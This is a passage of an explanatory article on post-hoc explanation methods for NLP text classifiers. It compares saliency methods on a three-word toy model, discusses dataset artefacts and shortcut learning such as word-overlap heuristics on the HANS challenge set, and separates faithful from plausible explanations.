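# Explaining NLP model predictions after the fact: saliency, training-data attribution and dataset-level diagnosis compared

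## What is a post-hoc explanation, and why is accuracy not enough?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model made a given prediction, computed after training without changing the model. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, developers often use these explanations for debugging, to check whether a model that gives the right answers does so for acceptable reasons. The models are neural networks with millions or billions of numerical parameters, and inspecting those parameters one by one reveals very little.

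Some researchers would rather build models that are interpretable from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, caution that claims of built-in interpretability also need testing. They give the example of attention, the mechanism many networks use to weight some input words more heavily than others. Researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on them.

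### The model to be explained

Most controlled comparisons of explanation methods concern text classifiers. A classifier takes a text x and returns one label y from a fixed list, for instance "positive" or "negative". It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that training has adjusted. The network combines the embeddings and produces a score for each label, called a logit, which can be any real number. A last step turns the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. With two labels that step is usually the sigmoid function:

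p = σ(f), where f is the logit and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a logit of 2 gives 88%, a logit of 4 gives 98.2% and a logit of 6 gives 99.8%. Raising the logit by two therefore adds 38 percentage points at the bottom of this range and less than two at the top. This matters later because some explanation methods measure changes in the logit and others measure changes in the probability.

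Two kinds of network appear repeatedly in the older experiments, LSTMs and BERT. An LSTM processes tokens in order and keeps a running summary. BERT, which Google released in 2018, processes all tokens together. Its developers trained it to fill in masked words in a very large body of text. Users then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of their own task.

Two datasets of film reviews also recur. SST-2 consists of texts of about 20 tokens, each labelled positive or negative, and IMDB has the same two labels on reviews about ten times as long. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) measured accuracies of 93.1% for BERT and 87.8% for an LSTM on SST-2, and 93.5% and 91.9% on IMDB.

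### Three explanations of one film review

Suppose BERT, fine-tuned on IMDB, labels the review "great movie, 6/10." as positive. The review is an example from *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021).

Saliency methods, also called feature attribution, use quite different formulas to score each token of the review for its importance to this prediction. The scores form a heat map over the text, where "great" might be pale and "6/10" bright. Instance attribution ranks the training examples by their influence on the prediction. The example "like it. Rating 8/10." might appear near the top, and the user has to work out what it has in common with the review. Dataset-level diagnosis looks for a pattern across many reviews. An analyst might count how often a numerical rating occurs with each label, or edit the ratings in many reviews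 and record what the model does.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran the editing test on 100 IMDB reviews that contain a rating. Deleting the rating changed BERT's predicted label in 9% of them. Replacing each rating r with 10 − r changed the label in 34%, and changing the rating to 1 in every positive review and 10 in every negative review changed it in 38%.

Those percentages describe the model overall, whereas a heat map or a ranking of training examples describes a single prediction. A highlighted "6/10" in one review does not establish that BERT follows ratings in general. We also cannot infer from the percentages what drove the prediction for a particular review, since reversing the rating left the label unchanged in 66 of the 100 reviews. Researchers often try to get from single predictions to the model's overall behavior by adding up explanations over a whole test set.

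### Artefacts in the data, shortcuts in the model

The rating is an example of an artefact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues define the term with a feature function f, where f(x) = 1 if the text x has some property and 0 if it does not. Let D be the training distribution and D* an ideal distribution that represents the task the model is meant to learn. The feature f is an artefact if f(x) and the label y are correlated under D but not under D*.

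The second half of the definition matters most, but it is hard to apply because nobody can sample from D*. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest imagining well-trained annotators with all the relevant expertise, who label texts drawn from wherever the model will be used. Even then, deciding what counts as an artefact requires a judgement about the task. The word "great" is not an artefact, because it goes with positive labels in any sensible version of sentiment classification. A rating also goes with the label, both in IMDB and in the real world, but it counts as an artefact because the task is supposed to be inferring an opinion from prose, and a rating states that opinion directly.

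An artefact is a property of a dataset, whereas a shortcut is a decision rule that a model learned from its training data and that one would not expect to hold if the data shifted slightly. A dataset can contain an artefact that a given model never picked up. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests for this with MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs in which one label is "contradiction". The odds of that label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent, but this does not show whether a model trained on the data uses the word. Ravuru and Srivastava took ten such surface features that a statistical test had tied to a label. They used a language model to edit each feature out of a sample of examples while keeping the correct label the same, then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. BERT depended on nine of the ten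 features, and RoBERTa, a similar network with more extensive pretraining, depended on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no" in the second, although its odds ratio was about 10.

The test does not always isolate a single feature, because an edit that removes one may disturb others, and the edits removed co-occurring features together. The measured drop is therefore an upper bound on each feature's effect. In an audit of 100 edits, 94 kept the right label.

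Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the procedure on SST-2 and IMDB, where the statistical test picked out sentiment words. One would expect such words to correlate with the label because they express it. In the editing test, BERT exploited none of the 13 words that could be checked. This is consistent with BERT responding to sentiment, because the edits had to preserve the sentiment of the review. An editor could swap one word of praise for another, and a classifier that responds to sentiment should then barely change its prediction.

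Artefacts can be granular or abstract. A granular artefact is a single token or another discrete unit, such as "never" or "6/10", which a heat map can at least highlight. An abstract artefact is a pattern over the whole input, such as the share of words that two sentences have in common. It is much harder to display because no single token contains it.

### What a good score can hide

Word overlap is also the best-known shortcut that accuracy scores did not reveal. It comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Crowd workers produced the 392,702 training pairs in MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which cover a range of genres. Each pair is labeled entailment if the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradiction if the hypothesis is false given the premise, and neutral if the premise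 does not settle it.

In an example from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model might get this right by working out who paid whom, or by using a crude rule that answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. The rule fails when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but does not entail that the actor paid the judge.

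Pairs that contradict the overlap rule are rare in MNLI. McCoy and colleagues counted 261 in the training set, compared with 2,158 that support the rule. Those 261 are less than 0.1% of the training set, so a model that got all such pairs wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on a test set with the same proportions. Accuracy on such a test set therefore cannot be used to distinguish a model that follows the rule from one that has learned to recognize entailment.

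They therefore built a challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), in which the rule is wrong half the time. It has 30,000 pairs, generated from templates, in three groups of 10,000:

- **Lexical overlap:** the hypothesis reuses words of the premise, as in the payment example.
- **Subsequence:** the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced".
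- **Constituent:** the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept".

BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On the HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the right answer, BERT scored between 95% and 99%. On the pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer, BERT scored 16% on lexical overlap, 4% on subsequences and 16% on constituents, where guessing would score 50%. It scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor").

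McCoy and colleagues tested two other explanations for this result: that HANS is simply hard, and that BERT is incapable of the distinction. Crowd workers did find HANS harder than MNLI, with 76% accuracy, but they did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, and three linguists averaged 97%. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT became almost perfect on HANS. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the templates, since BERT still failed on certain sentence types that the extra data left out. Even so, the gain suggests that the original result was due more to the training set than to the architecture.

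The BERT result has held up. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained the model ten times and got an average accuracy of 84% on MNLI and 52% on all of HANS. The model answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the HANS pairs. Ravuru and Srivastava report HANS accuracies of 52.4% for BERT and 74.5% for RoBERTa.

Later generative models, which take the task as a written prompt and respond with text, vary widely. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested several on samples of MNLI and HANS in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024). The table shows some of their results beside BERT's. The three HANS numbers in each cell are for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent.

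| Model | MNLI accuracy (%) | HANS, rule right (%) | HANS, rule wrong (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 | McCoy and colleagues |
| GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | 85.6 | 96.7 / 95.8 / 96.7 | 100 / 73.5 / 80.0 | Yuan and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B, no examples | 54.3 | 99.0 / 99.7 / 95.9 | 42.2 / 6.0 / 0.8 | Yuan and colleagues |
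| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, no examples | 57.7 | 66.9 / 61.6 / 77.8 | 40.7 / 53.8 / 34.9 | Yuan and colleagues |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B, three MNLI examples | 57.8 | 100 / 99.8 / 99.6 | 3.6 / 3.1 / 1.6 | Yuan and colleagues |

BERT and GPT-4 are less than two points apart on MNLI but as much as 84 points apart on HANS. In the last two rows, adding three sample pairs to the prompt left LLaMA2-Chat-70B's MNLI score unchanged but pushed its HANS answers almost entirely to "entailment". Lopsided HANS scores don't prove that a model uses an overlap rule, because a model that answered "entailment" to everything would produce them too. BERT's 84% on MNLI rules this out for BERT, but a score in the fifties on a three-label task is weaker evidence against it.

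Min and colleagues found that GPT-4o, without examples in the prompt, reached 91% accuracy on MNLI and 82% on HANS. Small models can still score close to chance. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports 52.3% on HANS for Gemma 3 1B, which has about a billion parameters.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested current large models on MNLI after deleting every noun from the sentence pairs, which leaves many pairs difficult or impossible for people to label. They measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each system kept, where 100% means no loss and 0% means guessing. Systems that answer directly, without a reasoning step, kept 36–72% on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote hypotheses specifically to fool strong models.

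The models might have memorised MNLI from the web, so the two researchers also assembled 368 new pairs around text written after 1 September 2026. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on new pairs in MNLI's style than on new pairs without its usual giveaways, such as a negation in a contradicting hypothesis. This suggests that the models relied more on shortcuts than on memory. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before answering, kept nearly as much of its accuracy on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%), though it was tested on only 400 items per task.

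### Faithful and plausible

Someone has to suspect a shortcut before they can build a challenge set like HANS to test for it. A post-hoc explanation might expose a shortcut nobody had thought of, but only if it is faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg define as accurately reflecting the model's reasoning process. They call an explanation plausible if it convinces people.

An explanation can sound right without being faithful to the model. Some systems add a second component that writes a justification in prose, trained on justifications that people wrote. Its output will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that it reflects how the classifier reached its label. A faithful explanation can also seem wrong. Suppose BERT labelled the film review "great movie, 6/10." positive because of the rating. A heat map with all its weight on "6/10" would be faithful, but a reader who expected "great"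 to matter might well dismiss it as a fault in the method.

Jacovi and Goldberg show why the distinction matters in practice with the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge would trust it without good reason.

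A developer also cannot tell which explanation is faithful just by looking. Bastings and colleagues applied four common saliency methods to BERT's prediction for one SST-2 sentence that mentions Eastwood. One method gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two gave it the lowest, and the fourth put it in the middle. Methods that define importance differently can be expected to disagree somewhat, but these results would not tell a developer whether the model relies on actors' names.

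Testing whether explanations help people doesn't establish that they are faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking heat maps and would make better decisions, although the highlights would not show how the model made its predictions. They also advise against having people judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

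They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model's computation, so there will always be inputs on which the two differ, and a determined search can find them. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree that can vary by model, task or region of inputs. A method might then be faithful enough to explain sentiment predictions on film reviews but useless for question answering.

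## How do saliency methods score the words of an input?

Saliency methods differ mainly in what a token's score measures. The score can measure the model's sensitivity to a tiny change in the token, the effect of removing the token, or the token's share of the output. A token can score high on one measure and zero on another, so two methods can score the same prediction differently even when both sets of scores are computed correctly.

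Researchers more often sort the methods by technique. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) distinguishes methods that use gradients, methods that change how a signal passes backwards through the network, and methods that fit a simple model to imitate the original one near a given input. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) also includes a group for methods that alter the input and observe the output. Such groupings help in estimating how much computation a method needs, but they can put quite different measures together. The gradient group, for instance, contains both the size of a gradient, which measures local sensitivity, and Integrated Gradients, which measures a share of the output.

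### A three-word example

Consider a toy sentiment model that knows only the words "superb", "brilliant" and "funny". The variables a, b and c stand for these words and equal 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The model's logit for the label "positive" is:

f = min(1, a + b) + 0.4c

"Superb" and "brilliant" are redundant, so the logit rises by 1 whether a review contains one or both. "Funny" always adds 0.4. A review with all three words has a logit of 1.4, or a probability of about 80%, and an empty review has a logit of 0, or 50%. Values between 0 and 1 represent a partly present word, which never occurs in a real review but which some of the methods feed to the model.

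It isn't obvious how much credit "superb" deserves. It could be none, because the prediction would be the same without it, or half a point, because the two redundant words together account for one point of the logit and nothing distinguishes them.

### Gradients

In a real network each token i has an embedding x_i, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. The gradient ∇_i f(x) is a list of the same length that gives the rate at which f rises as each of those numbers rises. The simplest saliency score is the size of this list:

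s_i = ‖∇_i f(x)‖

The size of the gradient can be its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, or its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. Either way, the score measures local sensitivity. Computing the scores for all tokens takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however long the text is. Because the score is never negative, it doesn't show whether a word supports the prediction or counts against it.

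Gradient times input keeps the sign by taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding:

s_i = ∇_i f(x) · x_i

If the model is linear, gradient times input is exactly the token's weight multiplied by its value, which analysts of linear models have long inspected. For any other model, it estimates how far f would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed constant throughout. The method therefore implicitly uses an all-zeros input as its baseline, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

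In the three-word example, a + b is 2, well above the cap of 1, so a small change to "superb" or "brilliant" has no effect and their gradients are 0. The gradient for "funny" is 0.4. Since all three inputs equal 1, both gradient methods give the scores (0, 0, 0.4). These scores sum to 0.4, while the logit is 1.4.

This problem is called saturation. The function has flattened out at the input, so its slope there no longer reflects how it reached its current value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that this can happen even without redundant words, using a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU is a common network unit that returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays flat. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so the only variable gets no credit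 for the output.

Gradients can also change abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a ReLU that outputs 0 until x exceeds 10. Gradient times input gives x a score of 0 just below that threshold and slightly over 10 just above it, although the output barely changes.

### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out measures the effect of removal directly:

s_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

This method takes one forward pass for the full text and one for each token, so about 21 passes for a typical SST-2 review and about 200 for an IMDB review. It needs only the model's outputs, not its parameters or gradients.

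Removing "superb" from the example leaves the logit at 1.4 because "brilliant" is still there, and the same happens if "brilliant" is removed instead. Removing "funny" lowers the logit by 0.4, so the scores are again (0, 0, 0.4). Removing both "superb" and "brilliant" would lower it by 1, more than twice as much as removing "funny", but leave-one-out removes only one word at a time. Testing every pair of tokens would take 190 extra passes for a text of 20 tokens and 19,900 for a text of 200, and would still miss a set of three redundant words.

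### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline input x′, which stands for "no information", and moves in a straight line to the real input x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

s_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∇_i f(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

With a baseline of zero, the path in the example sets a = b = c = t and raises t from 0 to 1. The sum a + b equals 2t, which reaches the cap at t = 0.5. "Superb" and "brilliant" therefore each have a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, which averages to 0.5. The gradient of "funny" is 0.4 throughout, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4).

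These add up to 1.4, the difference between the logit at the input and the logit at the baseline. The property is called completeness, and it holds for Integrated Gradients on almost any network:

s_1 + s_2 + … + s_n = f(x) − f(x′)

Completeness makes each score a share of a definite total. It also lets us check the computer's approximation of the integral, which adds up gradients at a finite number of points. Suppose we measure the gradient at the end of each of three equal steps. Only the first point lies below t = 0.5, so "superb" and "brilliant" get 0.33 each and "funny" gets the highest score. The scores add up to 1.07 instead of 1.4, so we know that three steps are too few. With 25 steps, "superb" and "brilliant" get 0.48 each and the total is 1.36. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to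 1,000 for a translation model. Each step requires a gradient, so the method takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as gradient times input.

Scores can add up to the correct total without being split sensibly between the words. Suppose the path first raised "superb" from 0 to 1, then "brilliant", then "funny". "Superb" would score 1, "brilliant" 0 and "funny" 0.4, which still adds up to 1.4. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that replacing the straight line with another path preserves completeness but may lose symmetry, the requirement that two inputs with the same role and the same values get the same score.

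Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line partly for its symmetry and argued that it was the only symmetric path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work produced counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it gives other sets of requirements that only Integrated Gradients satisfies. Such a result is only as persuasive as its requirements, none of which refers to language.

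### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a text, the method adds the words one at a time in some order, records how much each word changes the output when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. For n words the formula is:

s_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S runs over every set of words that does not contain word i, |S| is the number of words in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only those words are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before i.

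Three words can be ordered in six ways. "Superb" comes before "brilliant" in three of them, adding 1 each time, and adds nothing in the other three, so its average is 0.5. The Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), the same as the Integrated Gradients scores, and they are complete in the same sense.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f = min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the entire output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 0.5 each, because the output stays at zero until both variables have changed from the baseline. They concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

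Exact Shapley values are out of reach for most texts. A review of 20 tokens has about a million subsets, and one of 200 tokens has about 10⁶⁰. SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), is a family of approximations. Its best-known member, Kernel SHAP, evaluates the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula to the outputs, with one coefficient per word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the weight of a subset with k of the n words as:

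π(k) = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of subsets of size k. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the fit must reproduce those two outputs exactly, which guarantees completeness. With 20 words, a subset of one word or of 19 has a weight of 0.05, nearly 50,000 times that of a subset of ten. If the fit includes every subset, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

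The other difficulty is defining v(S), since a classifier needs some input in place of the missing words. Kernel SHAP usually fills the gaps from a fixed reference, as though words occurred independently of one another, which they do not in real sentences. Most subsets of a review are incoherent, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that a network's responses to inputs so unlike its training data might distort the scores. The same concern applies to Integrated Gradients, whose faded embeddings do not correspond to any words.

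### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model that imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure for text as follows:

1. Make many altered copies of the text, each with a random set of words removed or masked.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the label in question.
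3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the probability from which words are present. The coefficients are the scores.

In symbols, LIME chooses the coefficients w that minimise

Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − w₀ − w · z)²

where z is a list of ones and zeros that marks the words present in a copy, w₀ is a constant and π(z) is the copy's weight. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words with a non-zero coefficient, so that people can read the result.

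A simplified LIME shows how the sampling affects the scores. Suppose it keeps each word with probability p, independently of the others, and gives all copies equal weight. Since a and b are now always 0 or 1, min(1, a + b) equals a + b − ab. The best linear approximation to the product ab is pa + pb − p², which leaves:

(1 − p)a + (1 − p)b + 0.4c + p²

"Superb" makes a difference only in copies that lack "brilliant", which happens with probability 1 − p, and vice versa, so each word scores 1 − p. With p = 0.5, "superb" and "brilliant" score 0.5 each and "funny" scores 0.4. At p = 0.6 all three words tie, and at p = 0.9 "funny" ranks first with 0.4, against 0.1 for each of the others. As p approaches 1, the scores approach those of leave-one-out.

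The actual implementation is more complicated. As Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe it, LIME first draws the number of words to remove, with every number from one to all of them equally likely, and then picks the words at random. If a word occurs ten times, all ten occurrences disappear together. The weight of a copy depends only on the fraction q of distinct words that remain:

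π = exp(−(1 − √q)² / 2ν²)

The bandwidth ν controls how quickly the weight falls as words are removed. At the default of 0.25, a copy that keeps 90% of the words has a weight of 0.98, one that keeps half has 0.50, and one that keeps a tenth has 0.02.

Mardaoui and Garreau derive the scores that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows, and their formulas cover cases like the three-word example. If the three words appear in a long review whose other words the model ignores, "superb" and "brilliant" get about 0.37 each and "funny" about 0.4 at the default bandwidth. With a very large bandwidth, which weights all copies equally, the redundant words get 0.5 and move to the top. So the ranking can flip in the real method as well, depending on the bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" has a negative score at a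 bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

They also find that if a model only checks whether certain words are all present, LIME gives those words large scores and the rest scores close to zero. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) similarly find that LIME recovers the gradient of a linear function, up to a constant factor, but that badly chosen parameters can make it miss important features. These guarantees are for simple models. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear formula if the classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the text. They suggest measuring how well the formula predicts the classifier's outputs on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

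LIME needs no access to the model's internals, but by default each explanation takes 5,000 forward passes, one for each altered copy of the input. Jukić and colleagues left it out of their comparison of saliency methods because running it on every test example for all their models was not feasible.

### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, aims to solve the saturation problem in a single backward pass. It runs the network on the real input and on a reference input, its name for the baseline, and records how much each unit's output differs between the two. It then works backwards from the final difference and assigns a share of it to each unit in the layer below. The central quantity is the multiplier, the change in a unit's output divided by the change in its input:

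m = Δy / Δx

A gradient is the ratio of the change in a model's output to an infinitely small change in its input. DeepLIFT computes this ratio over the whole change from a reference input, so it can pass credit through a unit whose gradient is close to zero.

In the example, the capped term can be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). From the reference to the input, the quantity inside the ReLU goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The multiplier is therefore 0.5, and "superb" and "brilliant" receive 0.5 each. "Funny" receives 0.4, and the scores are complete.

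This rule, called Rescale, is also flawed, because it gives all the credit for the minimum of two numbers to the smaller one. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second rule, RevealCancel, that tracks positive and negative contributions separately and comes closer to the Shapley values in such cases.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, also hands the output down layer by layer. In its original form, each unit j divides its relevance R_j among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it:

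R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / Σ_k x_k w_kj] · R_j

where w_ij is the weight of the connection from i to j. There is no reference input. In the example the ReLU outputs 0, so it has no relevance to pass on, and "superb" and "brilliant" get nothing. "Funny" gets 0.4, and the remaining 1 stays with the constant in the formula. The result is the same as for gradient times input, and this is no coincidence. Shrikumar and colleagues report that the original LRP rules are equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor, provided one leaves out the adjustments for numerical stability. Later variants of LRP use other rules.

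Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP scores can depend on how a network is built and not just on what it computes. They constructed two networks that give the same output for every input, and both methods scored the two networks differently, while Integrated Gradients did not. Two training runs could in principle produce such a pair. Whether this is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. The difference is not useful to a developer who cares only about inputs and outputs, but faithfulness is usually defined in terms of the model's reasoning process, which might differ between two networks that give the same answers.

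Transformers such as BERT also contain operations that the original LRP rule does not fit. In attention, the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, whereas the rule assumes fixed weights. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, divides the relevance equally between the two quantities. It also adds rules for the function that turns attention scores into proportions and for the layers that rescale a network's internal values. It still needs only one backward pass, which matters for models with billions of parameters.

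### The same prediction, ranked differently

The table collects the scores for the three-word example. All of them are correct applications of the method's own definition.

| Method | What the score measures | Cost for n tokens | "superb" | "brilliant" | "funny" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Local sensitivity | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Gradient times input | Share of the output, estimated from the local slope | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
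| Leave-one-out | Effect of removing one word | n + 1 forward passes | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| LRP, original rule | Share of the output | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of the change from the baseline | Usually 20–300 gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values | Share of the change, averaged over orders | Up to 2ⁿ forward passes if exact | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
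| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | Share of the change from the reference | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Simplified LIME, p = 0.5 | Average effect of removal | 1 forward pass per altered copy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Simplified LIME, p = 0.9 | Average effect of removal | 1 forward pass per altered copy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Leave-one-out is the best fit for finding the single word the prediction depends on, which here is "funny". Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are better for explaining where the logit of 1.4 came from, and they show that "superb" and "brilliant" supplied most of it. A developer who looks only at the first four rows might conclude that the model ignores two words that it responds to strongly.

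Redundancy of this kind is common in real reviews, because a critic who likes a film tends to say so several times. It can also make leave-one-out miss artefacts. If a review contains a numerical rating and plenty of praise, and either would be enough for a confident prediction, the rating could score close to zero even though the model has learned to use ratings.

### Settings that change the scores

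Different versions of the same saliency method can score words differently. For BERT, Bastings and colleagues tried six versions of the plain gradient, two of gradient times input, eight of Integrated Gradients and nine of LIME, and the choice of version sometimes made a large difference to how well a method found a shortcut.

A saliency method can explain either the logit or the probability. With two labels, the gradient of the probability is the gradient of the logit multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is the same for every token in the text, so the choice doesn't change the order of gradient scores. It doesn't change the order of leave-one-out scores either, because the probability always rises with the logit. It can change the order of Integrated Gradients scores, because p(1 − p) varies along the path. Suppose "funny" added 0.55 to the logit instead of 0.4. Integrated Gradients on the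 logit would give (0.50, 0.50, 0.55) and put "funny" first. On the probability, it would give about (0.110, 0.110, 0.104) and put "funny" last. "Superb" and "brilliant" have all their effect in the first half of the path, where the probability is more sensitive to the logit, while part of the effect of "funny" comes later, when the sigmoid has begun to flatten.

The choice also matters when averaging scores over a test set. Because the probability barely changes at high logits, an average of probability scores gives little weight to the model's most confident predictions. With more than two labels, a word that raises the logits of all labels equally gets a high score on any one logit but does not affect the probabilities.

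Gradient methods also have to reduce each token's gradient, a list of several hundred numbers, to one score. For example, if two tokens have the two-number gradients (3, −3) and (1, 1), their L1 norms are 6 and 2 and their L2 norms are about 4.2 and 1.4, so both norms rank the first token higher. Their means are 0 and 1, which reverses the order. The mean is hard to justify because it measures the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same small amount, and there is no reason to think that this direction is significant for the model. Gradient times input uses the direction of the token's own embedding, which at least corresponds to strengthening or weakening that word in the input.

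Whether a method keeps the sign of its scores can matter as much as how it ranks the words. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, applied several methods to one prediction of a small sentiment model. All of them marked the word "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient times input showed that it counted against a positive label.

The scores from Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP depend on the choice of baseline. For text, the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros, the average embedding, or the embedding of a special token for a masked word, an unknown word or padding. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has no signal and produces a neutral prediction. They use the zero embedding, even though it is not a valid input, because they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

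A baseline that contains some signal can reduce a word's score to zero. In the example, suppose the baseline were a = b = 0.5 and c = 0, perhaps because the average embedding in a collection of film reviews is mildly positive. The sum a + b would start at the cap and stay above it, so Integrated Gradients would give (0, 0, 0.4). Completeness would still hold, because the logit at this baseline is already 1. Checking the sum of the scores can therefore reveal too few steps but not a poor baseline. Averaging over many baselines avoids relying on a single one. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that DeepSHAP extends DeepLIFT in this way, and Expected Gradients does the same for Integrated Gradients. The scores then account for the difference between this prediction and the model's average output on those baselines.

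Leave-one-out and LIME need a way to remove a word, which raises a similar problem. Deleting "not" from "this film is not bad" produces a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing "not" with a placeholder shows that a word is missing, but the result depends on how the model learned to treat the placeholder. BERT's mask token appears constantly in pretraining but normally not in fine-tuning, while the token for unknown words may appear in fine-tuning too. A change in the output after masking can therefore combine the effect of losing the word with the effect of the placeholder.

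LIME and sampled Shapley values also vary from run to run. More samples reduce this variation, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's scores converge, but their bound on the number of samples needed grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, too fast to be useful in practice. It is easier to repeat the explanation with a different random seed and check whether the top words stay the same, but this tests only the sampling error. A badly chosen bandwidth or mask token can give the same misleading ranking every time.

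### What a list of scores leaves out

A list with one number per word cannot show how the words work together. Compare three models of two words, both present:

- min(1, a + b), where either word is enough
- a × b, where the model needs both
- 0.5a + 0.5b, where each word adds half a point regardless of the other

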